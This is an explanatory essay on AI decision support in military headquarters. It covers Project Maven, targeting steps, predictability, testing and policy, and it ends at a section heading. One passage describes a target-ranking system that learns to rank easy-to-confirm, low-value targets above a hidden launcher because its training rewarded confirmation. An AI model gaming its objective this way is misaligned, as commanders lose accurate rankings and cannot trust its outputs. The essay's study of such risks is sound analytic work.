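# When AI decision support helps military operations and when it adds risk: predictability, visibility and evidence

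## What AI decision support does in a military headquarters

A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments, targets or plans to a person who decides. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on intricate decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), and developers wrote expert knowledge into them by hand. AI decision support replaces many of those hand-written rules with machine learning, in which software extracts patterns from large numbers of training examples. Militaries now use it to sort intelligence, propose targets, match weapons to targets and draft plans. A person formally keeps the decision, whereas autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

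Ukraine has a system called Delta, Israel has Gospel and Lavender, and China is experimenting with its own. Palantir builds the main American one, the Maven Smart System.

### Project Maven since 2017

In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The team began with software that picked out objects in images and video. Google worked on it but let the contract lapse after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

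Cukor wanted to tie intelligence (finding things) more closely to operations (acting on them), and the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, was willing to work with him. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes their work. Soldiers and private companies revised the software in 90-day cycles, timed to a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. The first experiment, in August 2020, went poorly. By 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting, and about 20 people were doing work that had taken some 2,000 in Iraq in 2003.

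The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, later took over the program. In May 2025 its director said the system had 20,000 active users (Breaking Defense, 2025). By early 2026 every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, held licences. The Pentagon then decided to make the system a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the budget (CSET, *Feinberg's new Maven directive*, 2026).

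### One target, from image to damage assessment

A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides American targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of what weapons could do, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. For an unplanned target, the Joint Chiefs' *JP 3-60* (2018) sets out a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage. Suppose the target is a truck-mounted enemy missile launcher parked at the edge of a wood.

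Before machine learning, trained analysts searched satellite images by eye, using software that stored and displayed them. Now image recognition models search the images first. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, by Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the corps, describes the process. The models scan hundreds of kilometres at once for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and each detection appears on a live map that the whole staff can see. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their decisions are used to improve the models. Analysts can catch false detections this way, but not launchers that the models miss. To find those, someone would have to search the rest of the image, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

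One detection is weak evidence, so the staff look for more, such as a radar return, an intercepted call, or a second image showing whether the truck has moved. They used to gather these by hand from separate systems. The Maven Smart System links the records and shows them on one map with the positions of friendly forces. People still judge whether the combined evidence indicates an enemy launcher.

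The next step is target nomination, the proposal to attack. Officers check the launcher against three documents the commander has already approved. The High Payoff Target List lists the kinds of target that matter most, the Target Selection Standards set how accurate and recent the information must be, and the Attack Guidance Matrix specifies how and when to attack each kind. The officers must also establish that the target is lawful. At this step the software mostly keeps records. Staffs planning air strikes have long kept their target lists in Excel and PowerPoint, and copies at different commands gradually stop matching. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), another CSET study, warns that such version errors risk civilian harm and fire on friendly troops. Maven's Target Workbench tool holds the nominations in one place and ranks them.

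Planners then have to choose a weapon for each target. Tanks, radars and bunkers require different weapons, and for a building the choice also depends on whether the commander wants to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently or destroy its interior. Planners have made these choices using separate databases and spreadsheets. Newer software can combine information on available munitions, aircraft, crews and refuelling, and suggest which weapon to use on which target. In 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a Maven tool that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign to which targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think such tools cannot replace planners' judgment at this step.

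The commander, or an officer acting for the commander, gives approval. Software used to do little more at this stage than carry messages, but it now sends the request up the chain of command with the evidence attached. Chabrier-Montijo reports that in a January 2023 exercise, the corps took a target through the special review for sensitive targets within two hours.

Once a person approves, Maven passes the target data and fire order straight to the older system that controls Army and Marine artillery, so nobody retypes coordinates. Crews still fire the guns and fly the aircraft. In the same exercise, the corps sent targets from its headquarters to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds. It also sent targets to an air operations center, which led to a B-52 dropping live bombs in North Carolina.

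After a strike on a launcher, analysts compare new images with old ones and judge whether it is destroyed, damaged or gone. Maven stores their assessments, and language models may soon draft parts of them. The assessments inform the next target list, so an error either sends a second strike against a wreck or leaves a working launcher off the list.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco sort what the software does along this chain into six functions:

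- Ingest: take in data of every kind, from sensor reports and weather to logistics records and social media, and keep the linked collection current.
- Generate: turn the collection into information for one user's job. An air defender gets likely threats and the units able to intercept them; a logistics planner gets the units about to run short of ammunition.
- Enable: let users build their own displays and workflows.
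- Automate: carry out the routine steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders.
- Share: pass information to other authorised users, filtered by classification and release rules.
- Interface: exchange data directly with older military systems.

Much of this is ordinary data management. The two CSET researchers studied two processes, ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, and concluded that the main obstacle in both was getting at data locked in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Software development was a lesser problem. So when a headquarters gets faster after adopting one of these platforms, some of the gain may come from shared records and some from machine learning. This matters for assessing risk, because a shared database can provide the gain from shared records without a model's errors.

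### Five kinds of software, five ways to go wrong

Wood and colleagues argue that critics and enthusiasts should stop talking about military "AI" in general, because an objection to one type of system often does not apply to another. At least five types matter in a headquarters.

Image recognition labels objects in pictures. It can miss or mislabel them, and does so more often when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. Soldiers using Maven told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed. They reported this to the developers, who reworked it for a wider range of conditions.

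Data fusion joins records from different sources that seem to concern the same object. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for instance, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media posts. The combined picture can be wrong even when every sensor is accurate, because the software may merge two trucks into one, count one truck twice or keep a position that is six hours old.

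Optimisation tools search for the best plan within stated limits, much as parcel companies plan delivery routes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider assigning aircraft to missions an ideal use. Such a tool can calculate correctly and still produce a bad plan if the inputs or the stated goal are wrong. For example, Army units' reports of their ammunition stocks have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and a resupply plan computed from them would reflect those gaps and errors.

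Language models summarise reports, draft briefings and answer questions in ordinary English. They typically fail by making false statements fluently. Asking a model to explain itself is a poor check because, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out, it can imitate a human-like explanation without giving the actual one. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an operations research officer at the US Army's V Corps, says in DVIDS's *The Brain of the Battlefield* that these systems need defined inputs, instructions and supporting data that match how the unit really works. Without that, he says, they risk producing outputs that are "inconsistent or not actionable".

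AI agents, usually built on language models, pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools, so an early mistake can affect every later step. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists repeatable behaviour and stable objectives among the testing assumptions that may not hold for agents.

One platform may contain all five. If a truck in an image is mislabelled as a launcher, the fused map can show a launcher, the optimiser can assign a bomber to it, and a language model's briefing can present it as an established fact. The officer who reads the briefing is several steps away from the image.

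### Predictability, and what it is not

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), wrote that the usual demand on military AI is that it should do what we expect, and for intelligible reasons. The first part of this demand is predictability, which has two senses. One is whether average performance holds up over repeated use, so that a system that scored 95% in tests will score about 95% on the next thousand images. The other is whether anyone can say beforehand what the system will do with a particular image, and whether it will be right.

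A system's average accuracy can hold steady even when its individual errors are unpredictable. Suppose a detector labels 1,000 vehicles and gets 950 right. If all 50 errors fall among 100 vehicles photographed on snow, the staff can check those 100 by hand and rely on the other 900. If the errors follow no pattern that anyone can find, the staff must check all 1,000 or accept that one label in twenty is wrong without knowing which. The detector is 95% accurate in both cases, and that average may stay the same from month to month.

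*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares six imaginary driving systems, each with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's outcomes depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger can use a simple formula to decide when to stay at home. For two more, the formula needs both features. The outcomes of the last two are so scattered across road and weather conditions that capturing any pattern, if there is one, would take a far more complex model. The paper argues that people should prefer the more predictable system, other things being equal, and even that predictability deserves priority over performance. The second claim is open to dispute in a headquarters, because a commander under missile attack may want the detector that finds more launchers, even if its errors are harder to predict.

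Reliability, meaning how seldom a system fails, is different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates the two because a failure can itself be predictable. For example, a detector that always misreads vehicles on snow is unreliable there, but its failure is predictable. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) also count as unpredictable those results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen when the system went into use. An allocation tool might find the fastest plan, as instructed, but leave a quiet sector without air cover because nobody had specified that the sector mattered.

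Understandability is how well a user can tell why the system gave an output and what would change it. The staff in the snow example can predict the errors without knowing why snow causes them. Engineers can also fully explain a failure the day after that nobody predicted, too late to help whoever relied on the output. Visibility is what users and supervisors can see of the system at work: its data and their age, its confidence, its changes and its errors. If the screen shows a label and a coordinate but not the image, an officer cannot tell that the truck stood on snow, so the headquarters cannot use the error pattern even if the developers know it well.

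None of these is a fixed property of a system. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), summarising the 2020 study in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, say that predictability and understandability are neither static nor universally measurable, and that they depend on the user's capacity to understand the system and on where it is used. An analyst who has used the detector for a year may foresee errors that a newly arrived officer would not. This is one reason habits formed on older equipment transfer badly. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate.

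### The risk of using a system, and of not using it

Operational risk is the chance that using a system, or not using it, leads to mission failure, friendly losses, civilian harm or unwanted escalation. People easily overlook the risk of not using an AI system, and then compare it with a staff that makes no mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall two human mistakes, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015.

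Slow planning also carries risks. The standard American cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours, so three or four days pass between a headquarters' guidance and the strike, even when everything works. A faster procedure exists for urgent targets, but only a few aircraft stand ready for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET researchers watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated when a couple of dozen known targets suddenly became urgent and the plan could not absorb them. In three days, the launcher at the edge of the wood may have fired, or it may have driven off and a farmer's truck may be parked in its place. A staff that is too slow can therefore harm civilians as well as lose battles. A fair assessment compares a staff using AI with the same staff as it would really work without it, including its use of spreadsheets, or with better ordinary software.

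People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what armed forces should do. Some want to field AI decision support quickly and improve it in use. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for example, recommend deploying new tools to command centers during real operations. Others would field a system only for tasks where tests justify it, and would agree with Taddeo and colleagues that the acceptable risk shrinks as the decision's impact grows. A third group wants strict limits on some uses, especially target nomination. Its concerns, which Wood and colleagues collect, are that the systems will lead to more civilian harm, strengthen people's tendency to defer to machines and erode meaningful human control.

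## The case for fielding quickly

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, he described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He judged that moving too slowly is more dangerous than fielding systems with "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not fully do what their users intend.

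Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also let a monthly Barrier Removal Board waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting and security approvals. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he added that the department now counts such barriers as operational risks.

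Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in a March 2026 video about the war with Iran that AI tools can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people always make the final decision on what to shoot (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran during Operation Epic Fury*). He did not name the tools. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want such systems in command centers soon, but with evaluators alongside them.

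### Why delay has a cost

The argument for fielding quickly starts with the volume of data. Coalition forces recorded 3,200 hours of video in the first month of the 2003 Iraq war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). Thirteen or fourteen people working eight-hour shifts could have watched all of it. Maven now processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). At 500 pages per person per day, reading that much would take 12,000 people. No headquarters has that many, so most of those pages would go unread without software, though nobody has published how many of them a commander needed.

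Speed also matters because the enemy is acting too. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. If a launcher crew can fire and drive off within 20 minutes, a headquarters that needs an hour to respond will attack an empty field, while one that needs ten minutes may hit the launcher. The faster side can also act again while the slower one is still responding to the previous move. Cooper relies on this reasoning when he speaks of deciding faster than the enemy can react.

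It is a good argument for quick decisions against moving targets, but Hegseth extends it to the speed at which the department acquires software. Buying models faster helps a commander only if the new models work better on that commander's problems. The unclassified memorandum also does not measure how fast any rival makes decisions, and it describes the United States as already ahead. The race may still matter because a country can lose its lead, but the memorandum gives no way to estimate how far six months of extra testing would set the United States back.

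People working without AI also make grave mistakes, and supporters of quick fielding are right to count them. In Belgrade in 1999, American planners struck the Chinese embassy when they meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases they checked still listed the embassy at its old address. In Kunduz in 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital on the no-strike list for their target and fired on it.

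Better sharing of records might have prevented either strike. It would also prevent some of the version errors that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn of, such as a site that one command has put on the no-strike list and another still lists as a target. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says Maven does the work of eight or nine separate systems. But if a shared list has the wrong address for an embassy, everyone who uses the list has the wrong address, and a faster staff would act on the error sooner.

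### Learning in use

Supporters also argue that this kind of software improves fastest when it is developed alongside the people who use it. "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," Colonel Cukor said in 2017. Probasco found that the XVIII Airborne Corps gave companies goals instead of fixed requirements and sometimes gave two or more companies the same task. At least 21 companies took part. Their engineers sat beside soldiers in exercises, taught them the system and noted what annoyed them, and Palantir's engineers joined several deployments abroad. General Michael Kurilla, then the corps commander, judged the team on how efficiently it handled targets, not on whether it met software milestones.

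At first the soldiers doubted that AI was useful for artillery. Later they trusted it enough to use it and knew it well enough to switch off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. They would have had trouble developing that kind of judgment in a laboratory test.

The corps' experience fits the memorandum less well than it first appears to. It is the best example of fast military software development, but a company called MORSE ran continuous test and evaluation inside the 90-day cycles. Most of the development also took place in exercises, where a bad recommendation wasted a practice round. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco draw the same lesson from the corps, and recommend that the Pentagon pay for data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. Hegseth asks for feedback from operators within days, but he measures success by usage and "mission impact" and does not require anyone to record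 errors.

### What the growth in users shows

A May 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A year later, Maven had 20,000 active users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. In October, the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, and the service had replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

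Mazol attributes the growth to people signing up once they see what the system can do. That is probably part of it, since the system spares staff officers the tedious work of copying coordinates between spreadsheets. But the growth is also a response to orders. Hegseth told the AI office to track usage and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. He also ordered a funding review of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. A commander who wants to keep an exercise budget therefore has a reason to adopt Maven whether or not it improves decisions. This makes user numbers weak evidence that the system improves operations, although they are good evidence that it is usable.

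### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure in the case for speed, the XVIII Airborne Corps' 20 people compared with 2,000 in 2003, comes from Probasco's 2024 study. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched an exercise. The corps was a formal partner in the research and shared data from the system.

Her claim is narrower than the slogan. She wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". She does not explain the basis for either count or what "performance" covered. The comparison takes up a few lines in her account of how the corps got the software built. It compares staff numbers and gives no accuracy figure for either team, so it cannot show whether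 the 20 picked the right targets as often as their predecessors did.

Accounts from 2003 make the ratio look doubtful. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, which Orban wrote during the war, describes what seems to be the same cell and gives its size as 25 people. One of the cell's officers told Orban that it had got support to special forces teams within two to three minutes. The U.S. Air Force tally puts 1,966 people in the whole air operations center on 21 March 2003. Probasco's 2,000 may well be that center's staff, though none of these sources connects the two figures.

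If so, the comparison is between a cell and a whole headquarters. The center ran an entire air war, with more than 41,000 sorties in 30 days, as well as refuelling, airspace control, and search and rescue. Only 842 of its missions, about 28 a day, went against time-sensitive or other fleeting targets. The corps' cell had 20 people and the center's equivalent had 25. Nobody has published the count needed to compare the two headquarters, which would cover everyone who supported the corps' 20, including people at the intelligence agencies that supplied satellite images and the company engineers in the room.

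The settings also differ. The corps fired at practice targets in exercises, with no civilians living among them and no enemy trying to hide. It worked mainly with artillery, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call air planning significantly more complex. Computing also improved in the nineteen years between the two teams. The air component's total bandwidth in 2003 was 783 megabits per second, less than some households now buy. Even without machine learning, a 2022 staff with modern networks and a good shared database would have needed fewer people than the 2003 staff did.

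The comparison still suggests that a small cell using Maven can keep pace with one of the fastest targeting teams of recent wars. It does not establish a hundredfold saving or justify cutting staff. Army leaders already hope for a thousand decisions an hour on whether to strike or dismiss a target. If 20 people made them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Ammunition and air sorties

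In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco ask where else such gains might be available and work through two cases. Neither system they propose exists, so their figures are projections based on the corps' experience and on how parcel companies schedule deliveries.

Their first case follows from Maven's success. Artillery that finds and fires at targets faster also runs out of ammunition faster. Stanley has raised the same worry about the Iran war, asking whether supply chains could sustain that pace of strikes for months or years. Resupply takes four steps:

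1. Forecast demand from planned targets and the enemy situation. Maven already holds most of this.
2. Find out what each unit has left. The Army is developing a digital replacement for the units' unreliable stock reports.
3. Write the order. With stocks and depots in the system, Maven could keep a draft constantly up to date for a commander to approve.
4. Plan the deliveries, using a live map of routes and threats. Army engineers are already working on such tools.

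The two researchers expect a delivery plan to take minutes, instead of the countless hours they say people now spend on it. Officers could use the time saved to react sooner or examine more options. The comparison with parcel companies is weakest at the fourth step because, as the researchers concede, UPS does not deliver off-road or under fire.

The second case is the 72-hour air tasking cycle. The first 12 hours, which go to the commander's guidance, would stay the same, but AI tools are expected to speed up the other 60.

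| Stage | Hours before flying begins | How staffs do it now | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate and rank targets | 60 to 36 | Spreadsheets and slides, with separate copies at each command | One shared list; faster, by an unstated amount |
| Choose weapons, assign aircraft | 48 to 18 | Planners contact units, then match aircraft, crews and tankers | Assignment in a few hours instead of 12 to 18 |
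| Write the orders | 18 to 12 | Staff settle call signs, frequencies and refuelling; older software formats the orders | Almost push-button, plus time for review |

Being able to change the plan late may matter more than the hours saved. The target list closes 36 hours before flying begins. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the tankers, the escorts and the timing of other flights. Planners rarely have time to work through all of those changes by hand, but an optimiser could give them several workable plans to choose from.

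The estimate of 12 to 18 hours comes from a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, but a 2024 manual confirms that the process has changed little since. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco do not predict how long the whole cycle would take with the new tools. In its DASH experiments, the Air Force has timed AI planning tools against human staffs, but on smaller problems than a full day's air plan.

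Both researchers acknowledge risks. Staff who rely on software to think for them may get worse at thinking for themselves. They may trust its suggestions too readily, or stop checking facts because they assume the system has already done so. Image classifiers trained on images from European winters may fail in a desert. The tools seldom warn users when an output is likely to be wrong, and they can report a wrong answer with high confidence. The researchers recommend limiting language models to narrow tasks, designing screens carefully, and training and certifying operators.

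One risk on their list is that leaders who see a plan appear in minutes may cut the people and hours that staffs need to judge it. Much of the projected gain in quality depends on staffs using the hours saved on scheduling for review, which these cuts would prevent.

### The data problem

The main obstacle in both cases is missing data, and sometimes only one fact is missing. Suppose a target requires four long-range missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two F-35s that can carry two each, and two pilots free to fly them. Only the squadron has a record of whether those pilots are qualified to fire that missile, so someone has to call and ask. If they aren't qualified, an optimiser without this information will still produce a plan that looks complete but that they can't carry out.

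Units hold on to such records because they worry that outsiders will misread them or find errors in them. The Pentagon resolved twenty years ago to improve data sharing. It has since made real progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of its own units, but little in sharing data on trucks, spare parts and pilots' qualifications. Hegseth's memorandum may help with these. It gave the services 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data, and anyone who refuses a request from the AI office must justify the refusal within seven days.

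That order addresses the bottleneck the two researchers found. The order to deploy new models within 30 days of release does not, because the researchers judge that commercial software can already do these jobs. The case for fielding quickly is therefore strongest for connecting records, where the gains do not depend on a model being right and staff can check an entry against its source. It is weaker for models that label images or recommend targets, because their errors are harder to see and a faster staff has less time to look for them.

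## The case for fielding only where tests justify it

People who want systems tested before they are fielded accept much of the case for speed, including that staffs waste hours on spreadsheets and that delay can lead to deaths. But they argue that a system's benefit depends on where and how people use it. A detector that helps one headquarters find launchers in summer can mislead another in winter, or mislead the same one after a new shift of analysts takes over. They therefore want whoever fields a system to show that it works for the specific task and users before anyone relies on it.

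On this view, tests should come first because mistakes are hard to detect in war. An artillery staff that mistakes a farmer's truck for a launcher and fires on it may see only wreckage in the next satellite image and record a launcher destroyed. When mistakes look like successes, a system can stay in use for months without anyone learning its error rate. The quick feedback that Hegseth wants from operators would not reveal that rate either. Test images avoid this problem because the testers already know what is in them.

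The Pentagon has long graded new equipment by Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in real operations). *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* points out that a model can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. One successful demonstration is good evidence that a radio works but much weaker evidence that a detector does, because it covers only one place in one season. The paper proposes grading AI on evidence from tests across many conditions, on whether the data suit the mission, and on whether the users are ready.

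### Scope, data and human use

In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) suggest that commanders ask about a system's scope, its data, and how people and software perform together.

Scope means what the system is and isn't for. A tool that shows which areas a sniper could see from a given point has a narrow scope, so its developers can state the job in a sentence and test it. At the other extreme, companies have advertised language-model products as a kind of "battle buddy" that lets the user identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone, all through one chat window. Testing all these uses thoroughly would be very hard, and the conversational format encourages users to try things that nobody has tested.

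Even a narrow tool can end up being used outside its scope when its surroundings change. Models that had predicted shopping and traffic well began to fail in 2020, as the pandemic changed people's habits. Engineers call this distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives in use differ from the data it was trained or tested on.

Probasco and colleagues compare military data with the data used in weather forecasting. Forecasters have enormous numbers of accurate measurements and understand the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable for only a week or so. Military data are far worse. Units with poor communications report late or wrongly, one busy sensor can supply a disproportionate share of the data, and the enemy hides and deceives. Simulated data can fill gaps for missiles and tanks, because engineers know the physics and can check a simulation against test firings. They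 cannot simulate political decisions this way, because nobody understands well enough how those decisions are made.

Many older tools would also fail this standard. Research cited by Probasco and colleagues found that, apart from physics-based models, few tactical or operational models had ever been adequately validated. Commanders have used them anyway, as an aid to thinking. Supporters of quick fielding can fairly ask why AI should meet a higher standard. One answer is that officers treat a campaign model they consult for a week differently from a new target list they receive every hour.

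The question about people covers training, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt) and the wording of outputs. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", Probasco and colleagues would prefer a screen to say that unrest followed within a set number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. An officer can then see that the figure is based on past cases, and can ask how many there were and whether this country's situation resembles them.

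Their recommendations treat permission to use a system much like rules of engagement, which commanders tighten or relax as conditions change. A commander would authorise a tool for a specific time, place and purpose, and withdraw permission when conditions no longer suit the tool. Operators whose tools support lethal decisions might have to pass an exam. Units would recertify often, and each would have an AI safety officer who records failures, as safety officers already do for other accidents.

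### Counting vehicles and predicting an attack

Suppose a corps wants software to count armoured vehicles in satellite images of a border region. The job is easy to state, and the staff can list the conditions that matter, such as snow, forest and camouflage. Analysts can count the vehicles in 1,000 images by hand and compare their counts with the software's. If the software gets 950 images right, its true accuracy in those conditions very probably lies between 93% and 97%. The staff can repeat the test with new images when winter comes, and any officer who doubts a count can open the image and check. The result holds only until the enemy changes its methods, for example by putting out decoys that no test image contained.

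Now suppose the corps wants to use software to assess whether the army gathering across the border intends to attack. The question is harder to define, because the troops may be there for an exercise or a bluff, and their leader may not have decided yet. There are also few past cases to learn from; Probasco and colleagues put the number for uprisings at hundreds at most. SCSP and CETaS (2025), an American and a British research group, list scarce data and the difficulty of modelling individuals' decisions as the main challenges in using AI for strategic warning.

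Testing such software would take a very long time. Suppose it has issued ten warnings at 90% confidence, and nine proved right. A system that is right only 70% of the time would do at least that well in about 15% of such trials, so ten cases are too few to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. Even ten comparable crises on one border might take decades to occur. The results would also be hard to interpret, because warnings change events. If the commander reinforces the border and no attack comes, nobody can tell whether the warning was false or the reinforcement prevented an attack. Nor can an officer check an adversary's intention by looking at an image.

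*Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner 2026) concludes that AI will not solve the problem of surprise in intelligence, because of limits in the data and in how AI reasons. Probasco and colleagues likewise think human analysts do better where there are few cases, because they understand more of the context. That judgment could become outdated as models improve, but the testing problem would remain. An excellent record of forecasting elections and prices would justify some trust in a model, but it would be weak evidence that the model can predict what one secretive general staff will do.

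The corps can still use AI in the crisis if it divides the work between software and analysts. RUSI's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* found that systems that try to predict an individual's behaviour are likely to be of limited value in assessing threats, but that software can make analysts more efficient by gathering material and flagging what matters. Software could count the vehicles, fuel trucks and field hospitals on the border and report changes since last week, while analysts judge what the changes mean. The staff can test the counts, and the analysts know that their own untested step is a judgment.

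### The predictability problem

Good test results still leave some risk. Taddeo and colleagues call this the predictability problem. They argue that designing, developing and deploying a system involves so many choices that nobody can account for every source of error. Even a system without errors could produce correct but unwanted results.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe such a case in *AI Decision Support Systems*. A system that ranks targets could learn to put low-value targets that are easy to confirm above high-value ones, leaving a hidden launcher at the bottom of the list. This could happen if its training rewarded confirmed targets, on the reasonable assumption that confirmation is a sign of quality. An engineer who looked for a bug would find none, because the software would be doing what its training rewarded.

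This makes responsibility harder to assign. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* notes that the law of war developed around weapons that commanders understand well enough to answer for. When such a weapon goes wrong, investigators look for user error, a mistake in design or purchase, or physical damage. With the ranking tool, they might find none of these. Taddeo and colleagues therefore place a duty of care on those who design, develop and use such systems. Whoever fields one accepts in advance that it may behave unexpectedly, and has to manage that risk.

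Taddeo and colleagues suggest adapting a principle from safety engineering, that risk should be as low as reasonably practical. Engineers who follow it keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would take far more effort than it is worth. For the ranking tool, an analyst could check 20 randomly chosen low-ranked targets a day, which would take little effort and soon reveal a launcher that the tool had ranked too low. Having a second team rank every item by hand would be excessive for a list of supply requests, but perhaps not for a list of buildings to bomb. Taddeo and colleagues say the principle is not enough by itself, and they also want certification and audits that cover the people and the software together.

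Human staffs also surprise their commanders, but officers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while the same model used at every combatant command can make the same mistake everywhere on the same day. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that safety-critical industries already have established methods for setting acceptable risk, and that advocates of rapid military AI use a supposed arms race with China to justify dropping them. It also criticizes vague descriptions of a system's purpose, because nobody can set an acceptable error rate for an undefined task.

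### What official rules require

Most official policy already favours testing. The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO adopted six in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. The newest American text is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June to replace a Biden-era memorandum.

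| Policy | What it covers | Testing | Traceability and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles | All Pentagon AI | Within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Auditable methods and data sources; a way to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| NATO principles | Allied military AI | Within defined uses, throughout a system's life | Outputs that people can understand and review; a way to switch the system off |
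| JSP 936 | British defence AI | Verification and validation, by suitably qualified staff | Designs clear enough for operators to understand and predict |
| NSPM-11 | AI across US national security agencies | "Rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification | The ability to monitor a system and correct it |

All four documents cover decision support, but none sets a pass mark, such as the error rate above which a staff must stop using a target list. They also contain little about integration, the work of connecting a tested model to a headquarters' own data and screens. NATO's strategy mentions integration only in connection with making different systems work together, although a model that passed its tests can fail when connected to an outdated feed.

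The United States has more detailed test methods in place or planned. The Pentagon issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled systems in December 2024. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress provided for a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. NSPM-11 requires the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, though part of that work may stay classified.

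NSPM-11 also distinguishes reliability from robustness, which means performing well even outside the conditions the designers intended. The vehicle counter could be reliable in summer but not robust enough to work in snow. The memorandum requires both, and the same section directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, note that it leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators (CFR). The officer who wants a tool may therefore also decide whether its tests were good enough.

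The standing of the Pentagon's 2020 principles is less certain. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The department does not appear to have formally withdrawn the principles.

### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

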